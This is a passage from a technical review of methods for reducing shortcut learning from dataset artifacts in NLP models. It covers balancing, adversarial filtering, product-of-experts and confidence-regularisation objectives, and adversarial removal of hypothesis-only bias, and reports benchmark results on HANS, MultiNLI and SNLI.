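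The formula fits two sets of edited data. In edited BoolQ questions, for a typical word, the label had changed in 43% of the examples containing it, and almost no word still correlated significantly with the label. In edited IMDb reviews, the label had always changed, and the correlations looked much the same as in the originals. But the proof assumes that words occur independently of each other and that label changes don't depend on which words an editor changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that human edits can't meet these conditions. For example, workers who add *not* whenever they need a contradiction violate them.

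### Balancing words but not their combinations

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that if any word can mislead a model, so can any phrase. They give a training set of four texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can label all four examples correctly by memorising the word pairs, without learning what *not* does. It would then probably mislabel "not very good" because it contains "very good", and it could only guess the label of "good" on its own.

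Balancing the pairs as well would rule out memorising them, but it would also leave nothing to learn, because only the pairs carry information about the labels in this dataset. More generally, if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the texts carry no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove the misleading correlations and still leave something to learn. Finding that level in a real dataset looks hopeless, because there are too many combinations to check. SNLI's 28,000 words can form about 390 million pairs, and most of those occur too rarely, if at all, for anyone to test them.

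Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable, because readers rely on likely assumptions to fill in what a text leaves out. Asked in 2022 who the president of the US was, a model should have answered Joe Biden. If the context was 2019, the answer was Donald Trump, and if it was the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer was Josiah Bartlet. A dataset that made these names equally likely would keep a model from learning the sensible default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, and they accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

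Some of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word *amazing* is useful to a system that only has to sort reviews, but they want to control for it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands language.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest training on more texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor instead of balancing datasets further, so that models learn how context changes a word's usual effect. They would also let models decline to answer or ask for more information, because models can be confident about ambiguous sentences. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence could be praise or a complaint.

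Their last suggestion is to stop fine-tuning on large datasets and give pretrained models a few examples or none. This has largely happened for NLI. But developers still fine-tune chatbots on mixtures of datasets, and these datasets have their own accidental correlations. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with about 940,000 public fine-tuning examples. The word *elucidate* appears about 2,000 times in these examples, 85% of the time in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded requests with unrequested code.

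Another 250 or so examples taught Tülu 3 to reject questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" But the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions. Either change made the model deny fewer true facts, and it still rejected over 90% of the questions with false premises. Balancing can thus work well once someone has found the correlation. Here, the researchers found it by searching for odd behaviour in the finished model and tracing it back to the data.

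### Which correlations matter

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers like pizza more than sushi, *pizza* predicts a positive review. But replacing *pizza* with *sushi* in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, so a model shouldn't use the word. If it does, it will fail on reviewers with other tastes. *Amazing* also predicts a positive review, but replacing it with *greasy* does change the sentiment.

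Eisenstein also shows how unlikely it is for every word to be uninformative, even in a tiny language. Suppose all reviews say that the pizza *was* or *wasn't* either *delicious* or *disappointing*, and half of them are positive. If 10% of the positive and 10% of the negative reviews use *wasn't*, that word doesn't predict the label, but 90% of the reviews with *delicious* are positive. We could make *delicious* uninformative by using *wasn't* in 90% of the negative reviews, but then 90% of the reviews with *wasn't* would be negative. Both words are uninformative only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use *wasn't*.

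Even then, the two words together determine the label, so a model has to use both. A word can therefore be essential even if it doesn't predict the label on its own, while some words that do predict the label are irrelevant to the task. Counting can't distinguish these cases, so Eisenstein concludes that someone has to use knowledge of the task to do so. The correlations worth removing are those between the label and words that could change without affecting it, such as the names of a film's actors.

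Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that the best-known NLI cues are needed to determine the label. Nobody can tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts its premise without seeing the *not*. Word overlap is similar, since replacing a shared word usually changes the label. Balancing can teach a model to ignore a director's name, but the model has to learn how *not* interacts with the rest of the sentence, which may be harder than judging sentences without it.

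This also complicates the evidence from challenge sets, because an example that keeps the cue but has a different label must also differ in some other way. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, got 56% of the HANS non-entailments right, compared with 94% of MultiNLI's own non-entailments with high word overlap. Joshi and colleagues suggest that HANS is harder partly because it uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on it may overstate how much a model relies on overlap.

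Balancing an irrelevant cue can fail too if another cue is present. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define balancing for a cue z as giving each example the weight

P(y)P(z) / P(y, z),

which makes cue and label independent. They trained image classifiers to tell low digits from high ones, with coloured noise as the cue. They then measured accuracy on the group of test images where the classifier did worst. Balancing raised it from 38% to 84%. When they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the noise, it was 56%.

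In a text experiment, Schrouff and colleagues had BERT predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. The cue was a meaningless ending added to words such as *the* and *my*. Balancing the data raised accuracy on the worst group from 9% to 40%. Accuracy on reviews where the cue was unrelated to the label rose only from 56% to 58%, so BERT had learned little that could replace the cue.

Adding data can also create a correlation. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *When More is Less* that adding chest X-rays from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of their comparisons, and that balancing did not always reverse the drop.

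### Deleting examples instead

Filtering deletes the examples that a cue solves, without requiring anyone to name the cue. The best-known method is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for a dataset of problems such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", in which a model has to decide what is too large.

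They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 problems, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the other problems into a list of numbers. The filter then repeats the following steps:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 problems.
2. Have each classifier predict the answers to the problems it did not train on.
3. Score each problem by the share of these predictions that are correct.
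4. Delete the 500 problems with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 75%.

It stops when fewer than 500 problems reach that score. This left 12,282 of about 44,000 problems.

Some of the deleted problems had a cue that word counts would miss. In one, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds them exciting. A model can solve this by matching the positive word *exciting* to the noun described positively. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how well the numbers RoBERTa uses to represent each problem separated the two answers. Filtering by word counts reduced the separation only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. The comparison is tilted towards AFLite because AFLite selects problems using the same numbers.

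Results on other test sets are better evidence. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS non-entailments.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88% | 28% | 22% |
| 182,000 random pairs | 57% | 20% | 14% |
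| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94% | 46% | 39% |

The filtered data gave better results than three times as much unfiltered data, although the constituent scores varied a lot between runs. But it did slightly worse than the full data on diagnostic questions about who did what to whom (70% against 73%), and worse than the random pairs on those that need world knowledge (54% against 56%).

A stricter filter kept only 92,000 pairs. RoBERTa scored 63% when trained and tested on the filtered data, compared with 93% on the original dataset. Training on 92,000 random pairs instead lowered that score by only about 4 points. Human accuracy also fell, from 88% to 78%, so the filter had probably removed some pairs that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. The filter also left some cues in place. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses still scored 48.5%, down from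 72%, though some of that score could come from labels that were no longer balanced.

Filtering can also remove small correlations that nobody has listed. Gardner and colleagues looked at a different filter, which keeps the examples on which a model's confidence varies most during training. The SNLI pairs it kept had far fewer words with a significant z than a random sample of the same size. But for a word like *nobody*, deleting the examples that fit the cue can mean deleting nearly every example with the word, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn the word from.

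### Making the training data more biased

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, draw the opposite conclusion from the limits of balancing. If subtle cues always survive, a mostly balanced dataset hides them and makes it harder to tell whether a model can resist them. They therefore propose evaluating models by training them on examples that fit the cues and testing them on "anti-biased" examples, which don't fit the cues. They recommend this only for evaluation and don't suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

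They tried three ways of finding anti-biased examples without a list of cues. The first two select examples on which a model has low confidence during training. One gives the model the whole input, and the other gives it only part, such as the hypothesis. The third groups examples that a trained model represents similarly and selects those whose label is in the minority in their group. On average over four datasets, removing the anti-biased examples from the training data lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the anti-biased tests by 8 percentage points with the whole-input method, 16 with the partial-input method and 33 with the grouping method.

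The table shows the results on MultiNLI with the minority-label method, except that the 88% is an average over all three methods.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Anti-biased test | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 72% | 57% |
| Random 79% | 90% | 72% | 56% |
| Biased 79% | 88% | 51% | 3% |

Scores on the ordinary test barely changed, but on HANS the model lost almost everything it had learned about non-entailment. This supports Tu and colleagues' finding that much of a model's robustness comes from the few counterexamples in ordinary data. Putting back 20% of the anti-biased examples closed about half of the gap on the anti-biased test, but putting back 70% did not close it completely. Reif and Schwartz conclude that better data collection helps but is not enough, and that models need better ways of learning from biased data.

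The methods Reif and Schwartz tested helped only slightly. Giving less weight to examples that a weak model finds easy raised accuracy on the anti-biased MultiNLI test from 50.5% to 50.7%, and filtering the biased training set raised it to 51.4%. On a dataset of duplicate questions, the two methods raised accuracy from 31% to about 33%, compared with 73.5% for training on the full data. This is a harsh test, because both methods rely on examples that can't be solved with the cue, and Reif and Schwartz had already removed all they could identify.

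## Training against a model of the bias

Unlike Reif and Schwartz's biased training sets, ordinary datasets contain some examples that contradict the cues. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes a way to make a model learn mostly from these examples without adding, editing or deleting any data.

The method first trains a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the cue. It then trains the main model in combination with the bias-only model, so that the main model gains little from predicting what the bias-only model already predicts. The main model runs alone at test time.

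Someone still has to know the cue to build the bias-only model. For word overlap in MultiNLI, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs, including the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For cues in the hypothesis, any classifier that doesn't see the premise can serve as the bias-only model.

### How the bias-only model changes the loss

Let p_j be the main model's probability for label j, b_j the bias-only model's probability, and y the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log p_y. For reweighting, Clark and colleagues use the weight 1 − b_y:

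L = −(1 − b_y) log p_y.

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and computes the loss from those:

p̂_j = p_j b_j / Σ_k p_k b_k, and L = −log p̂_y.

The bias-only model stays fixed, so only changes in the main model can lower this loss.

Suppose a premise contains all the words of its hypothesis. The bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the main model gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. The table shows the loss and how strongly each kind of training pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. The strength of this push is 1 minus the probability of that label.

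| Correct label | Loss, ordinary | Loss, product | Push, ordinary | Push, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Neutral | 1.20 | 2.54 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

If the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate, eight out of ten such pairs are entailments. In ordinary training, those eight push the main model's entailment score up by 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 and the other two push it down by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model learns that overlap means entailment. With the product, the eight push the score up by only 1.3, while the two counterexamples push it down by 1.7. The pushes cancel once the main model gives each label a probability of one third. After that, the main model can lower the loss only by using something other than overlap.

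The method therefore depends on the counterexamples already in the data. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently arrived at the same objective and showed that without counterexamples, when the bias-only model predicts every label perfectly, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing. They recommend collecting or generating more data in that case.

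Reweighting achieves a similar balance less exactly. In the example, the eight entailments have a total weight of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the two counterexamples have 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Entailments still make up 47% of the total weight, more than the third they would have if the three labels were balanced, so overlap remains a weak cue for entailment. Weights of 1/b_y would balance the labels exactly.

### The assumption behind the product

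The product has a justification in probability theory. Split an input x into the cue x_b and everything else, x_r. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(x_b | y, x_r).

Now assume that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once we know the label. The last factor is then just p(x_b | y), which is proportional to p(y | x_b) / p(y), so

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(y | x_b) / p(y).

The product of the two models learns p(y | x), and the bias-only model supplies p(y | x_b). If the labels are equally common, p(y) is constant and can be ignored, so the main model learns p(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the cue. This is useful because one usually can't remove the cue from a sentence and train on what remains.

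The formula also explains why accuracy on ordinary test sets tends to fall. Suppose the rest of the input gives the three labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the cue gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, as before. The combined probabilities are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, so two thirds of such inputs in the dataset are entailments. The main model on its own predicts "neutral" and gets these entailments wrong, even if its training went perfectly. Its prediction is better only where overlap no longer predicts entailment.

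The independence assumption rarely holds exactly in natural language, because a word like *not* is a cue but also helps determine the label.

The bias-only model's probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose that when the words overlap, it gives entailment a probability of 0.95 but the true share is 0.8, with the remainder in each case split evenly between the other two labels. The main model then does best by giving entailment a probability of about 10% on those examples, so it learns to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that, with two labels, such errors make the main model's predictions worse once they pass a certain threshold. They found that the bias-only models in common use were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often they were right.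 Correcting their calibration before training the main model gave higher accuracy on challenge sets for NLI and fact-checking.

### Tests with a planted cue

To compare the objectives, Clark and colleagues put a digit at the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis and trained a bias-only model that saw only this digit. In the test set the digits were random. There were three versions:

- In the "indicator" version, the digit matched the label 80% of the time.
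- In the "excluder" version, it matched only 3% of the time, so it nearly ruled out one label.
- In the "dependent" version, a second digit at the end of the hypothesis showed whether to trust the first. In 80% of examples the end digit was 0, and the first digit matched the label 90% of the time. In the rest the end digit was 1, and the first digit was random.

The table shows test accuracy. The last row is for a model trained with random digits, which is the best one could expect.

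| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Random digits in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did little against the excluder because the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so almost every example got the same weight. Reweighting needs at least a few examples that don't follow the bias, and here only 3% didn't. The product still worked because the bias-only model had already ruled out the unlikely label, so the main model gained nothing by ruling it out again.

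The product over-corrected in the dependent version, which breaks the independence assumption. The bias-only model didn't receive the end digit, so it always gave the label indicated by the first digit a probability of about 79%, by the figures above. That is far too high when the first digit is random. The main model did receive the end digit, and it learned to cancel the error by lowering its own probability for that label. The bias-only model was removed at test time, but the correction remained, so the main model gave the label an average probability of 22.5%, where 33% would have been neutral.

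Learned-mixin, Clark and colleagues' remedy, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here softmax turns scores into probabilities, h is the main model's last hidden layer for the input, and w is a vector the model learns along with its other parameters. If g(x) is 1, this is the ordinary product, and if g(x) is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. In the dependent test, g was about 1.9 when the first digit was reliable and almost exactly 0 when it was random. The average probability for the label indicated by a random digit was now 34.5%, close to neutral.

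This freedom creates a new problem. The main model can set g(x) to 0 everywhere and learn the cue itself, which amounts to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore tried adding a penalty to the loss:

R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) log b)), with H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j.

H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. For bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 when g(x) = 0, 0.64 when g(x) = 1 and 0.16 when g(x) = 2. The penalty discourages the main model from ignoring the bias-only model, and λ controls how strongly. As Xiong and colleagues note, learned-mixin loses the product's theoretical guarantee because g can vary.

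### Results on HANS and question answering

Clark and colleagues also tested the objectives on existing challenge sets. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and the bias-only model looked for the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. VQA-CP has questions about images. The most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set. The bias-only model was given only the question type. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and the others are accuracies.

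| Training | HANS (BERT) | MultiNLI (BERT) | Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 80.6 | 39.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 | 41.6 | 80.6 | 40.1 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 | 47.2 | 78.6 | 39.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 | 42.3 | 80.4 | 48.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 | 51.8 | 75.9 | 52.1 |

No objective was best on every test. Reweighting did best on HANS but barely helped on the other two challenge sets. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty did best on both question-answering tests. It also did best on the quiz dataset TriviaQA when the training set had no questions about places, raising accuracy on such questions from 41% to 48%.

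The results with the entropy penalty are probably too optimistic, because Clark and colleagues tuned λ on the test set. They acknowledge this and explain that they had no other data with a similar shift. The best λ ranged from 0.005 to 2 across their experiments, so the choice matters a great deal. On one version of Adversarial SQuAD, g averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

Knowledge of the test also improved the SQuAD figures. The bias-only model ignored pronouns and numbers because the added sentences never share those with the question. When it counted all words, the entropy variant's gain was about 6 points instead of 9.

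The HANS average hides a large loss on entailments. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that Clark and colleagues' product got 71% of the non-entailments and 65% of the entailments right. In Sanh and colleagues' own runs, ordinary BERT got 27% of the non-entailments and 98% of the entailments right.

### A better bias-only model can cost more

He, Zha and Wang compared three bias-only models on MultiNLI. The first used only the hypothesis, and the second used both sentences as unordered bags of words. The third used hand-picked features such as shared words and negation. It labelled every HANS pair as an entailment, so it had captured the overlap shortcut completely. The table shows the results for BERT. The HANS figure is the average F1 score for non-entailments, which is low if the model misses many of them or wrongly predicts many.

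| Bias-only model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS non-entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 6.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Bag of words | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| Hand-picked features | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The version with the largest gain on HANS also lost the most on MultiNLI. That fits the theory, since a bias-only model that predicts more of the labels leaves the main model fewer examples to learn from.

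The hypothesis-only version's large gain on HANS is harder to explain, since that version can't detect overlap between two sentences. Longer training may be part of the reason. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with the product but only four without it, and Tu and colleagues found that extra passes alone tend to raise HANS accuracy. In a 2022 talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He noted that pretrained models fine-tuned for longer had outperformed this kind of debiasing.

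The trade-off was worse when He and colleagues trained a weaker main model, a network that compares the words of two sentences but ignores their order. With the bag-of-words bias-only model, its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72% to 56%, and its F1 score for HANS non-entailments reached only about 9. The bias-only model had already captured almost everything this network could learn, whether or not it was a shortcut. When the bias-only model used the hand-picked features instead, the network lost slightly less accuracy on MultiNLI and its F1 score reached 40.

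Deleting the examples that the bias-only model got right worked much worse than the product. With the hand-picked features, BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell to 52%, and it labelled nearly all HANS pairs as non-entailments. It had learned the opposite shortcut because most of the overlapping pairs left in the training data were counterexamples.

### Lowering confidence instead of the weight

Confidence regularisation aims to avoid the loss of accuracy by continuing to learn from the examples that the cue solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, begin by training a teacher, which is an ordinary model of the same type as the main model. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities t_j in place of the original labels, but with lower confidence where the bias-only model does well:

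s_j = t_j^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β), and L = −Σ_j s_j log p_j,

where β = b_y, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. If β is 0, the teacher's probabilities don't change. As β approaches 1, they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of labels.

Suppose the teacher sees an entailment pair and assigns 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. If β is 0.1, the targets are 0.87, 0.065 and 0.065. If β is 0.8, they are 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, so the main model still learns that the pair is an entailment but learns not to be confident about it.

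Utama and colleagues compared this with the other objectives, using BERT and averaging over five runs. They used one bias-only model for overlap and another that took only the hypothesis as input. The "hard" column shows accuracy on the matched MultiNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training | HANS (overlap version) | Hard MultiNLI (hypothesis-only version) | MultiNLI (hypothesis-only version) |
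|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 64.9% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Product of experts | 69.2% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 78.3% | 84.6% |

Confidence regularisation matched the product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI, where the overlap version of the product lost 1.6 points on the matched test set. It gained less than the product on the hard items. Some of its benefit does not depend on the cue, because training on the teacher's unscaled probabilities already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

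Utama and colleagues also found that most of the accuracy lost with the product of experts was on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MultiNLI, but also the poor performance on HANS.

Confidence regularisation is weaker when a cue predicts most of the labels. In the Quora dataset of duplicate questions, word overlap is enough to label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. The bias-only model was right with over 80% confidence on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Most targets were therefore close to uniform and gave little training signal. On the non-duplicate questions in PAWS, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 10% to only 20%, while the product of experts raised it to 50%. On the duplicates, accuracy fell from 97% to 71% with the product of experts and to 91% with confidence regularisation.

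### A recent study on SNLI

Mathew (2026) used this approach in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, training a small ELECTRA model on SNLI with a hypothesis-only model to capture the bias. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of test items on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

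Despite the title, the loss is a form of reweighting. Each example has the weight

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε),

where c is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label, and ε is a small constant. This differs from Clark and colleagues' reweighting in an important way, because c doesn't depend on whether the bias-only model is right. If that model is 90% confident of the wrong label, the example is a strong counterexample, and Clark and colleagues would give it almost the maximum weight. Here it gets one of the lowest weights.

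The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. At 57.7%, a main model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of the items, so only the lower figure fits the reported agreement of 45.0%. With that lower figure, even a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time. The study did not include HANS, so it offers little evidence about the product of experts or about shortcuts in general.

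### When nobody knows the cue

If cues are easier to learn than the task, a model that can't learn much should learn mainly the cues. It could then serve as the bias-only model without anyone having to identify the cues.

One way to limit a model is to make it small. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million, on all of MultiNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy. To see what it had learned, they looked at 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all of which had a negation word in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for another 51%, most of which had high word overlap. The small model had learned the two best-known cues in the dataset, though it may have learned others that nobody looked for.

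Another way to get a bias-only model is to stop training early. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) added a digit to 30% of MultiNLI's hypotheses, and the digit usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost all test items where the digit matched the label and wrong on almost all where it didn't. To capture real cues, the paper therefore trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three passes and used it as the bias-only model.

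The table compares these versions with ones that target overlap. All the main models are BERT.

| Training | Bias-only model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Product of experts | Briefly trained BERT | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | Overlap features | 84.3% | 69.1% |
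| Confidence regularisation | Briefly trained BERT | 83.9% | 67.7% |

The gains on HANS are about as large as when the cue is known, but the product loses more accuracy on MultiNLI. A general weak model classifies more of the training examples correctly than a classifier that sees only overlap, so it leaves the main model less to learn from. It may also cover more cues. When Utama and colleagues used confidence regularisation, the version without a named cue did slightly better than ordinary training on all four other NLI datasets they tried, while the overlap version did worse on two.

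Both groups looked for ways to recover the lost accuracy. Sanh and colleagues added the ordinary loss to the product's loss with a weight of 0.3. MultiNLI accuracy rose to 83.3%, but accuracy on HANS non-entailments fell from 56% to 41%. Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the bias-only model during training by replacing its probabilities with

b_j^α / Σ_k b_k^α,

where α falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. This raised the product's MultiNLI accuracy to 81.9% and lowered its HANS accuracy to 66.8%. On the Quora data, when α fell all the way to 0, the gains on the challenge set disappeared. A model can evidently pick up a shortcut even at the end of training.

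The bias-only model must not be too good. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a bias-only model of 41 million parameters. Judged only on HANS non-entailments, the resulting main model was their most successful, with 97% correct. But it got only 3% of the entailments right and scored 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger bias-only model could do much of the task itself, so the main model received little training on the examples that model solved and specialised in those it got wrong.

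It's unclear how confident a weak model should be. Utama and colleagues wanted theirs to be over-confident so that it would separate biased examples from the others more clearly. They chose a model that was right on 60–70% of new examples but made over 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. According to Xiong and colleagues' analysis, such a poorly calibrated model should make the product over-correct, which may explain some of the accuracy the product lost.

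Later, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, attached the bias model to the main model's early layers and trained both at once. He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, treated very high confidence in an ordinary teacher model as a sign of a shortcut. For those examples, they moved part of the label's probability to an extra dummy class, which they ignored at test time. With BERT, this gave 81.2% on MultiNLI and 68.1% on HANS, about the same as the products with weak models.

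### Are the easy examples really useless?

These objectives reduce what the main model learns from examples that the bias-only model gets right. This makes sense if the main model would solve those examples with the same cue as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether the two models use the same cue. They took the examples that both an ordinary BERT and a biased model labelled correctly, deleted one word at a time, and measured how much each model's score for the correct label fell. When the two patterns of falls were very different, they concluded that the models had relied on different words. Two people judged 1,000 examples by eye, and the automatic measure agreed well with their judgements.

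On MultiNLI, BERT relied on different words from the biased model in 32% of these examples, whether the biased model was a hypothesis-only BERT or TinyBERT. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it did so in about a third of them when the biased model saw only the claim, and in close to half when it was TinyBERT. In one MultiNLI example, the biased model predicted a contradiction mostly from the word *never*, while BERT used *never worked* in the hypothesis together with *worked* in the premise, as a person would. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data.

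Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that BERT could be using a different cue on those examples rather than the intended feature, which would weaken this conclusion. The usual assumption is also right more often than not, because the models did rely on similar words on the other two thirds of the MultiNLI examples. It held best for contradictions, where BERT often relied on the same cues as the biased model, and was least reliable for entailments in most settings. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest making the weights depend on the label as well.

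Clark and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own method. They would prefer one that keeps the easy examples and makes the model solve them without the cue. They suspected this would require controlling how the model processes each example, which changing the loss alone does not do.

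## Removing the shortcut from representations and weight updates

Controlling how a model processes an example requires changing something inside the model. A neural network turns text into lists of numbers, called representations or activations, and computes its answer from them. If the cue occupies an identifiable part of these numbers, or of the weights that produce them, one could remove only that part.

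### Training an encoder against a second classifier

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues tried this with InferSent, an NLI model built from LSTMs. Separate encoders turn the premise and hypothesis into vectors, and a classifier predicts the label from both. The researchers added a second classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone, so it has to rely mostly on cues.

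The second classifier learns to lower its own loss, L_hyp. The hypothesis encoder learns to lower

L_NLI − λ · L_hyp,

where L_NLI is the main classifier's loss and λ sets the strength of the removal. Because of the minus sign, changes to the encoder that make the second classifier worse count as improvements. Researchers call this adversarial training. One has to know that the cue is somewhere in the hypothesis, but not which words carry it.

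The same researchers explain the reasoning behind the formula in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019). An ordinary model predicts the label y from the premise P and the hypothesis H, and it can often do so without looking at P. It couldn't ignore the premise if it had to predict P from H and y. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H).

The method treats the last term as a constant and uses the second classifier to estimate p(y | H). If a model ignores the premise, p(y | P, H) equals p(y | H), so the first two terms cancel and the cue gives the model no advantage.

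They also tried a version without a second classifier. It pairs some training hypotheses with random premises, keeps the labels, and reverses the weight update to the hypothesis encoder. This penalises the model for getting the label right without a relevant premise. The table shows accuracy on SNLI and on its hard items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training | SNLI | Hard SNLI |
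|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Second classifier | 83.6% | 66.3% |
| Random premises | 78.3% | 55.6% |

Both versions did worse on the hard items, although a model that had stopped using the cues should have done better on them. The encoder may have lost useful information about the hypothesis, or the hard items may contain cues of their own.

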